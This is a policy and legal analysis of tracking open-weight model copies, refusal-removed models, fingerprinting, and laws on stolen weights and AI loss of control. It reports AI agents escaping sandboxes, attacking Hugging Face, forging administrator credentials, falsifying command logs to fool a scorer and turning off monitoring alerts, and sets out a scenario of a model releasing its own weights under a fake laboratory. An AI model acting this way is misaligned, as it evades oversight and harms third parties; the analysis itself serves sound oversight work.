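The drift figures count against this defence, since hardly any applications kept the terms of AI-specific licences, but they don't refute it. GitHub contains students' exercises as well as companies' products, and the 2025 study doesn't report these separately. An application's licence also doesn't show what its developer uses the model for. For example, a hospital could follow every rule on use but forget to copy the rules into its repository.

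A stronger criticism is that licences may deter legitimate researchers while criminals ignore them. Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for researchers testing how easily they can be removed, so a careful university may decide not to run the experiment. Developers could reduce this problem by explicitly allowing good-faith safety research.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, because a law also applies to people who never accepted a licence. California's AI Transparency Act combines the two approaches. Developers of certain AI systems must include a hidden label in the content those systems generate, and their licences must require licensees to keep the labelling feature. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.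 This gives a business a legal reason to comply even if copyright doesn't cover the weights, but the developer still has to find out about the removal.

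## Whether copies and modified versions can be tracked

A developer can enforce a licence or request a takedown only against a copy it knows about. After it publishes a model's weights, it learns about other copies from other companies' records or from people who publish their own versions.

### What each step leaves behind

Suppose Larch's developer publishes the weights on Hugging Face and Ana downloads them. Hugging Face's servers record her request. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the developer can see daily download totals, which don't show whether ten downloads came from one person or ten. For an extra charge, the developer can get a log of individual requests with the time, the country and region, and a scrambled code in place of each user's identity. From that log, the developer could tell that somebody in Finland had downloaded Larch twice, but not who it was.

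Ana then quantises Larch so that it fits on a laptop, and uploads the smaller file to her own page. When Ben downloads it, the request doesn't appear in the developer's log. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that people who re-host a model don't have to require a login, even if its developer did, so users can download it without leaving a login record.

Suppose Ben fine-tunes his copy of a model and merges it with another model. The simplest kind of merge takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights, so the new file contains neither original set intact. Hugging Face has a label for a model's parent, but Ben may leave it blank. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) collected more than 2.5 million model records and pieced together family links from several kinds of description, because no single kind was complete.

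| Step | What it leaves | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A request in the host's records | The host, and the developer as totals or anonymised logs |
| Published compressed version | A new page, often naming the original | Anyone |
| Published retrained version | A new page, which may not name the original | Anyone who finds it |
| Published merge | A new page, which may name some or none of the parents | Anyone who finds it |
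| Private copy of any of these | Nothing public | Whoever runs the machine |

If Ben keeps the merged model on a server at work, even his employer may not know what it is. Hugging Face shows an organisation's administrators how much data each member has downloaded, but not which models.

### How many forks there are

At the end of November 2026, Hugging Face had more than 3 million public models, of which over 170,000 were derived from Alibaba's Qwen. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. Four more months at that rate would add about 22,000 to 26,000, so the two Qwen counts are consistent.

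In August, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's number. Alibaba may have included other sites, but the total also depends on what counts as a derivative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found 18 direct descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1, of which 13 were compressed copies and only five had been trained further. *The ATOM Report* (2026) leaves out compressed re-uploads and anything with five or fewer downloads. It also relies on the parent label, so it misses forks whose makers left it blank.

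Most public models are rarely downloaded. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of the August report, reports that 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Just 1.5% of the model pages accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Still, forks of forks get some use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models at least two steps removed from an original received 7% of downloads.

Download counts are a poor measure of use, partly because of what they include. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site normally counts requests for a small settings file rather than for the weights, even when a request only checks the file's details. A program that starts on a new cloud machine every morning may add a download a day for a single user.

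The download count can also be far too low. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A company could build a service of that size from one download, and copies shared on a disk aren't counted.

### Models altered to stop refusing

People who remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests often advertise this in its name, which makes these versions easier to count than most other modified models. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" in models' names, labels and descriptions, then filtered out other kinds of AI, such as image generators. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 model pages from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. A single popular Qwen model had 38.4 million.

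Sokhansanj also tested the labels' accuracy by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its judgements about compliance matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of a sample of 300. These results are good evidence that many of the altered models do what their names suggest, but testing 20 models can't show how many of the 8,608 do. Some may be harmless storytelling models, because one of the search terms was "roleplay".

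*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) later counted altered models separately from copies of them. 10a Labs searched for pages published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and looked through the accounts of known producers. It then used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates and discarded about 30% as false hits. The rest included 3,471 altered originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Nobody checked the sorting by hand. The totals are for pages, and some pages may contain the same weights.

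Removing an original often achieves little because compressed copies remain, mostly on other people's accounts. There were 2.4 compressed copies for every original. Three accounts had published 52% of them, so Hugging Face could remove many at once. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that versions of its files persist elsewhere.

Other counts differ because they cover different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), cited by 10a Labs, used a map of the links between models to identify about 11,000 uncensored ones. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reported more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

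The security vendor ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models advertised as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) warns that ThreatDown has a commercial interest in such findings. The 22 million figure counts downloads, not people, and is hard to reconcile with Sokhansanj's earlier lifetime total, because it equals half of that total in a single month. Interest may have grown quickly, or ThreatDown may have included a few heavily requested models that Sokhansanj's search missed.

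These numbers also don't measure how many people use the models to cause harm, since the police, for example, could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. The developer of a tool for removing refusals told NPR that AI models are tools, and objected to a few large companies deciding what everyone may ask. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended altered models, and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous.

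### Recognising a model by its weights or answers

People can recognise a fork even if it is mislabelled. Researchers have developed tests, usually called fingerprints, that compare a suspect model with a known one. Some use features the model already has. Others look for a watermark, a hidden mark the developer added before release, like the one Mistral found in its leaked model.

Someone with both files can compare the weights directly. *SELF* (2025) describes a method based partly on singular values, a set of numbers that measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. Suppose a thief disguises a table W by reordering its rows and columns:

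W′ = PWQ,

where P and Q only change the order. W′ looks different from W but has exactly the same singular values. SELF turns such features into a distance between two models and treats anything below 24 as a match. Six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 all came out below 13, while older methods missed some of them.

Someone who can only send questions to a suspected copy has to compare its answers with the original model's. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) does this by asking for a random word and adding text designed to make the original favour one word of a pair, such as one animal over another. If the suspected copy shows the same preferences across many pairs, the two models are probably related. In one test, the method correctly matched 95.6% of related models.

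A developer might watermark Larch by training it to give a particular odd reply to a secret phrase. Testers then send the phrase to a suspect model and look for the reply.

All these methods can produce false matches, and even a low rate matters when someone searches a large collection. Suppose a test catches 95.6% of Larch's descendants and wrongly matches 1% of other models. If 1,000 of Hugging Face's 3 million models descend from Larch, the test will flag 956 of them and about 30,000 unrelated models. The 1% is invented, and some methods do better. *FPEdit* (2025) reports no false positives in a check of whether ordinary questions set off its watermark by accident, but the test was small, so the result is weak evidence about millions of models.

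A dishonest developer could also fake a match by searching for a phrase that happens to produce an odd reply from someone else's model, then claiming to have planted it. Depositing the secret phrase with a third party before release would make such a claim harder. Even a correct match shows only that two models are related. A match with Qwen doesn't show whether the maker of the fork had permission, though the licence for most Qwen models gives everyone permission.

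Compression does little damage to the newer watermarks, but further training and merging can remove some older ones. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several watermarks on models fine-tuned with LoRA, the low-compute method people used on LLaMA. One earlier watermark disappeared completely. KinGuard's own watermark lasted better and stayed almost intact when the researchers merged the model with one specialised in mathematics. The new watermark in *CTCC* (2025) also mostly survived, but in one test on Llama 2 it worked only about 41% of the time after fine-tuning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its watermarked models kept their marks after training on general instructions or medical conversations.

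These results are encouraging for recognising ordinary forks. They are weaker evidence that a watermark would survive a thief who knows how it works and tries to remove it, because most of this fine-tuning was brief and done for another purpose. The researchers were also testing their own methods, and KinGuard's results show how badly an earlier method can perform when someone else tests it.

### Finding a copy nobody has reported

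Fingerprints work only on a copy that testers can inspect or query. If police seized a server containing a suspicious model, Larch's developer could probably tell whether the model came from Larch, but it couldn't test the model while the server was in a locked room with no internet connection.

Some private copies are visible by accident. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 self-hosted model services that anyone could reach over the internet, many of them poorly secured. Investigators could in principle send fingerprint questions to such services, though querying other people's servers may raise legal problems. A copy behind a company's firewall wouldn't appear in this kind of search.

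Every request to a hosted model arrives at the provider's own servers, so the provider doesn't have to look for the model. It can read the requests and connect those from the same account over weeks. If it misses something, it can go back to its records when it learns what happened.

The Strategist notes that a local copy involves no company server and no automatic data collection. Other people may still have useful records. A cloud company knows which customer rents a machine, and the victim of an attack may have traces of it. The chairmen of two US House committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Some evidence comes from users' own statements. NPR's evidence about altered models includes posts on X and a cybercrime forum, and a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone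 had used one to research explosives. These sources overrepresent careless and boastful users, so they are weak evidence of how common such uses are.

### Chinese models inside American companies

The same chairmen encountered the tracking problem while investigating businesses that were not hiding anything. In their November report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they warn that Chinese open-weight models are spreading through the American economy much as cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment did. They point out that an AI model can be renamed and built into other products without disclosing its origin.

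Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised the warning as saying that removing these models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword applies those figures to embedded foreign technology, with Huawei and ZTE as its main examples. It says of AI models that "replacing them can take months of work", although tracing them is far harder than locating a piece of equipment.

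The companies' evidence fits the shorter estimate better. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. It had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and running expenses. Airbnb said it ran its Qwen models on servers in the United States. Both companies said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap".

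The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Running it there does less to address the chairmen's concern that a model may carry hidden behaviour from its training, because the weights are the same wherever they run.

It also doesn't help a customer who doesn't know which model a product contains. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, released its Composer 2 model and disclosed only later that it was built on the Chinese model Kimi. The chairmen recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models in a product. Such a list would depend on suppliers knowing and admitting what they used, though a customer with access to the weights could check it with a fingerprint.

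### Whether a model could publish itself in disguise

An unknown model on a download page might have been put there by the model itself. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Sean Goedecke starts from the problem that the largest models need too much hardware to hide. A stolen copy of Claude Mythos might occupy 20 or 30 advanced chips, and the owner of those chips would notice. Goedecke suggests that the model could avoid this problem by getting people to run it willingly.

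In this scenario, a model under test gains access to its own weights, uploads them and announces them as the first release of a fictitious laboratory, perhaps with its own website. Companies that host open-weight models compete to offer strong new ones, so they start running it, and users connect it to their tools. The original developer probably recognises the model before long, but by then copies have spread widely. Someone abroad will host it even if American law forbids doing so.

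Goedecke thinks getting the weights would probably be the hardest step. The published copies wouldn't remember escaping or need a shared plan. They would only tend to think like the original, which leaves open whether they would pursue anything together. The rest of the scenario is easier to believe. DeepSeek was little known before its first open release, and the anonymous user who posted Mistral's model in 2024 attracted attention within days.

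An honest start-up could show bills for months of computing, staff whom other people had met, and checkpoints saved during training, all of which a disguised model would struggle to fake. An outsider could rerun a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether the result came close to the next checkpoint.

Fingerprints could show whose model had been found, but mainly with the help of the leading developers, since only they have the weights of their unreleased models. Outsiders could compare the model's answers with those of known models, but this might mislead them, because a start-up's model trained on Claude's answers would also resemble Claude. A close match between the weights would be much stronger evidence.

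Even that match wouldn't show whether the model had published itself or a human thief had published it, because the file would be the same in both cases. To find out, investigators would need tamper-proof access records, like those that would help to settle whether OpenAI's weights left, and records from the site that received the upload.

These checks would be most useful before anyone hosted the model. A hosting company could ask an unknown laboratory for its training records and give the major developers a few days to compare the weights with their own. This would delay honest newcomers slightly, and it would fail if a competing host offered the model without waiting.

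## How the law separates data breaches, stolen weights and loss of control

A developer that discovers a copy of its model on someone else's server may have to tell a regulator as well as the server's owner. Under data-protection law, the duty to tell a regulator depends on whether personal information leaked. Under the newer American AI laws, it depends mostly on whether anyone was harmed. A company can therefore be clearly required to report a stolen customer list but not a stolen model.

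### What counts as a personal data breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a security breach, accidental or not, that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person.

The organisation that decides how to use the data must notify its national data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected, or make a public announcement if contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort.

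Lawyers have long experience with ordinary data breaches. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes one in which hackers obtained names, email addresses, locations and user IDs. Within days, a California resident sued OpenAI and Mixpanel for failing to protect the information.

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach applies whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent, but the duty to report falls on the organisation whose data the intruder reached. In July 2026 that was Hugging Face, where the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those datasets contained personal data covered by the GDPR, Hugging Face or its customers may have had to notify an authority. The breach rules probably didn't require OpenAI to report what its agents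 had done to another company's data.

This arrangement works badly when the victim doesn't notice the break-in. Two of the companies that Claude broke into didn't know until Anthropic contacted them, so a 72-hour deadline could hardly have started before then.

### Whether weights contain personal data

Stolen weights are a harder case because the file contains numbers rather than records. A thief can't search Larch's file for a name, but if the thief runs Larch and types the opening words of a sentence from its training data, Larch might complete the sentence, including somebody's phone number.

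Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagreed that December, saying in its Opinion 28/2024 that authorities should decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain such data by asking it questions, even by accident. Authorities have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

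Whether Larch counts as anonymous could therefore change if its weights are stolen. While Larch is hosted, its developer can filter phone numbers out of its answers and block an account that keeps trying to extract them. A thief can try as often as they like without any filter, and can examine the weights directly. The board expects stronger evidence of anonymity for a model that is open to the public than for one that only employees can use. A developer that relied on filters to call Larch anonymous would struggle to defend that claim after a theft.

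Later work on memorised text makes it harder to argue that weights never contain their training data. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but the models they tested had not memorised most books. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

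These court cases were about copyright, so they don't show how often a model memorises private details. A model is more likely to memorise famous novels and songs because they appear many times in training data, while a private person's phone number may appear only once. But a model that has memorised only a few people's details could still fail the board's test.

The theft of Larch's weights can therefore be a personal data breach if a thief could realistically recover personal data from them. The developer would then have to notify an authority, but it would have trouble saying whose data had leaked, because it wouldn't know what personal data Larch had memorised. An open-weight release isn't a personal data breach, even if the weights contain personal data, because no security has failed. The developer would still need a lawful basis for publishing the data.

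### Stolen weights and loss of control in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with the model itself. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which it calls frontier models. The enacted text, available as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

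| Event | When it becomes a critical safety incident |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies the weights without permission | It results in death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of the model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results; the law defines the risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
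| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | It shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception |

Stolen weights and loss of control are separate entries, so nobody has to decide whether a theft is also an escape. But neither is reportable until someone dies or is physically injured. If a thief copies Larch's weights, its developer doesn't have to report the theft at the time. If the stolen copy contributes to someone's death a year later, the developer may have to report the theft, but it may never learn that the death is connected to it.

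Lawmakers knowingly narrowed the law. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The Act doesn't define loss of control, and specialists have described this part of it differently. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* includes "loss of property" among the harms that make a loss of control reportable, but the enacted text doesn't. The difference matters because an agent that breaks into a company is much more likely to damage property than to injure anyone.

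SB 53 does more to prevent the loss of weights than to ensure that it is reported. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. In it, they must explain how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that lost its weights through carelessness might therefore have violated its own framework, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the law didn't require it to report the loss.

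The public would learn little from the reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a much broader reporting rule. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the June 2025 version, which gave large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It listed "escape of the model weights" alongside theft, unauthorised access and accidental release. The text didn't define "escape", but it presumably covered a model that copied its own weights out, since theft and accidental release were listed separately.

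The list also included unauthorised use of a model, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting by itself in ways no user had requested. An event counted, even if nobody was hurt, if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

This is the closest any of these American texts comes to treating the loss of the weights as more important than who took them. A burglary, a mistaken upload and self-exfiltration would all have been reportable on the same terms, though a deliberate open-weight release would not have been reportable.

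New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, sets out the new definitions, which closely follow California's. Unauthorised copying of the weights now counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

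The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. That is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the developer of a stolen model would still not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the July break-in

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face under California's SB 53. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

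KQED is right that most of the law's categories don't apply because no one was injured, but it overstates the exclusion for tests. Only the clause on deception, which doesn't require an injury, excludes tests, and it excludes only those designed to get a model to deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

OpenAI might therefore have had to report the incident if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls. Evidence published after KQED's story gives this argument some support. Agents created false administrator credentials for themselves, and some falsified the record of the commands they had run.

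However, the investigators thought those falsified records were meant to fool the automatic scorer, and a court might see false credentials as ordinary hacking rather than deception. The state would also have to show that the conduct materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI probably had no clear duty to report, but this is less certain than KQED's account suggests. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities anyway.

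The outcome would have been different under New York's original text, which would have been in force by July if lawmakers had not changed it. The agents acted in ways that no user had requested, and OpenAI's controls failed badly. OpenAI could have avoided reporting only by arguing that these events were not evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, which would have been difficult after hundreds of agents had attacked another company together.

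KQED contrasts SB 53 with California's data-breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose a breach. A company hacked by an escaped agent may therefore have to disclose the breach even though the agent's developer does not have to disclose the escape. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other developers may have had failures they didn't disclose. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but that the work isn't finished.

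Criminal law is hard to apply to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told KQED that people would probably call it cyber-espionage if a foreign state had carried it out. It would then likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But prosecutors generally have to show that the accused accessed the computer knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing.

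### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed a law that would make some developers keep a way to turn their systems off. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

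The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend individual accounts and shut down the whole system. The company would also have to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown or a milder measure. The company could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

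Some incidents would count even if nobody came to harm, such as a model interfering with a shutdown command or hiding its actions from a monitoring system. So would loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. One of its examples is a system "attaining without such authorization access to the model weights" of its own model. The system wouldn't need to copy the weights anywhere. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had good reason to find out whether its agents ever reached the research model's weights.

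The bill's list of covered incidents does not include theft of model weights by people. SB 53 does cover such theft, but only when someone dies or is injured. If both were in force, neither would require a developer to report a stolen model as long as nobody was hurt and the model itself did nothing unexpected.

The definition also depends more on the system's aims than most definitions of the danger do. Alan Woodward argued that the agents in the July incident were only trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them, and a company could use that argument as a legal defence. The department could reply that OpenAI never intended the agents to collect other companies' credentials.

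The bill's biggest weakness is its exclusion of "red-teaming or other structured testing". The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during structured tests. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which plainly didn't include Hugging Face's servers. But it doesn't define other structured testing, so a company could argue that its agents were still taking the test when they attacked someone else. Lieu could fix this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

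A company that only publishes weights would probably escape the bill altogether. To be covered, a company has to meet all of these conditions:

- It operates the technology, or a system that includes it.
- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

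The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. Putting a file online for download doesn't look much like a hosted service. But a large cloud company that ran the downloaded model for its customers could be covered, and would then have to be able to turn off its own copy.

The department would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make weights available. It could use these updates to include publishers of open weights, but those publishers would still be unable to shut down copies on other people's machines.

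### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials haven't waited for new laws. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its records of the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* incorrectly states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model; the model responsible for most of the attack had never been released.

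California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws, and its title page doesn't cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. The state also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

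Bonta comes close to treating an escape as an ordinary security failure. In the complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument makes legal sense for the state, because OpenAI would be easier to blame for a badly run test than for behaviour nobody could have predicted.

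According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Most of these incidents probably fell outside SB 53, which makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes an injury. The Kill Switch Act might not have covered them either, because they happened during testing.

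Another allegation may fit SB 53's deception clause more closely. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's discovery that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If agents did this during everyday work, the exclusion for tests wouldn't apply, but the state would still have to show deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk.

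OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

The fines could be small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, but it could count differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the practices. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to it than the fines.

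Four days before Bonta sued, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they use "loss of control" far more loosely than the statutes do. Their examples include agents getting into an Australian government health database, sending a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassing a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts.

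### The European Commission's inquiries

The EU's AI Act addresses loss of control before anyone is hurt. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among these risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

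A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act is more specific about weights. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. It asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, whether someone else copies the weights or the model copies its own weights out. Signatories have therefore committed to telling the Commission about stolen weights even if the thief has not yet used them.

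In October, the Commission asked both companies for information about the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies had already volunteered some documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient. The office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

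*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

The main legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Several lawyers think this exempts the incidents, since they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. More broadly, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, considers Europe's existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

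The lawyers' argument is good for OpenAI's research model, which was not on the market, but weaker for the few attacking agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test its agents in the real world, but it would be odd if a sandbox failure gave a company more legal protection.

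The Commission can also point out that the Act requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. If that duty began only at release, a developer could ignore risks during the period when this summer's worst incidents happened. A court may eventually have to decide what the exemption covers.

### How each law applies to the four cases

The same event can be reportable under one of these laws but not under another. The table assumes that each law covers the developer and the model. New York's original text also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm for every event. A deliberate open-weight release wouldn't by itself be a reportable incident under any of these laws.

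| Law | Only actions get out | Harness and credentials get out | Weights get out | A copy sustains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | If the agent reaches personal data; the victim reports | If someone uses the credentials to reach personal data | If a thief could recover personal data from the weights | As for weights, plus any personal data the copy steals |
| SB 53, and the final RAISE Act from 2027 | After death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model dangerously deceives its developer | As for actions, if this counts as loss of control | After death, injury or catastrophic harm | As for actions or weights |
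| RAISE Act as first passed | If the model does what no user requested | As unauthorised use | As theft, accidental release or escape | As escape of the weights |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | If the agent pursues an unintended goal outside testing | Usually not, if a person is using them as intended by the thief | If the model reached its own weights outside testing; not for human theft alone | If it pursues an unintended goal outside testing |
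| EU code of practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, whether a person or the model copied them | Yes, if it copied the weights out |

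## What containment can mean after deployment

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep a way to turn off their hosted systems. Many people would call that containment, but the word also has a narrower technical meaning and a much broader political one.

In the narrow sense, containing an AI means boxing it, or limiting what it can sense and affect. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) includes boxing in a list of control methods borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, uses "containment" far more broadly in the 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, to mean a society's power to limit a technology or stop it altogether at any stage, through laws, company rules and public norms as well as engineering.

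Whether containment has failed can depend on which of these definitions is used. When OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes in July 2026, containment in the narrow sense failed. Under Suleyman's definition, the result was mixed, because OpenAI eventually traced the agents and halted their model. Nobody can confine a model that anyone may download, but a society might still limit the harm it does.

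For a deployed system, it helps to separate five more specific meanings:

- Isolation keeps a system from reaching anything outside its own machine.
- Custody keeps the weights where the developer put them.
- Shutdown stops the developer's servers from running the model.
- Built-in limits restrict what a copy can do, even on a stranger's computer.
- Outside defences make it harder for a copy to spread or cause damage.

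### Isolation

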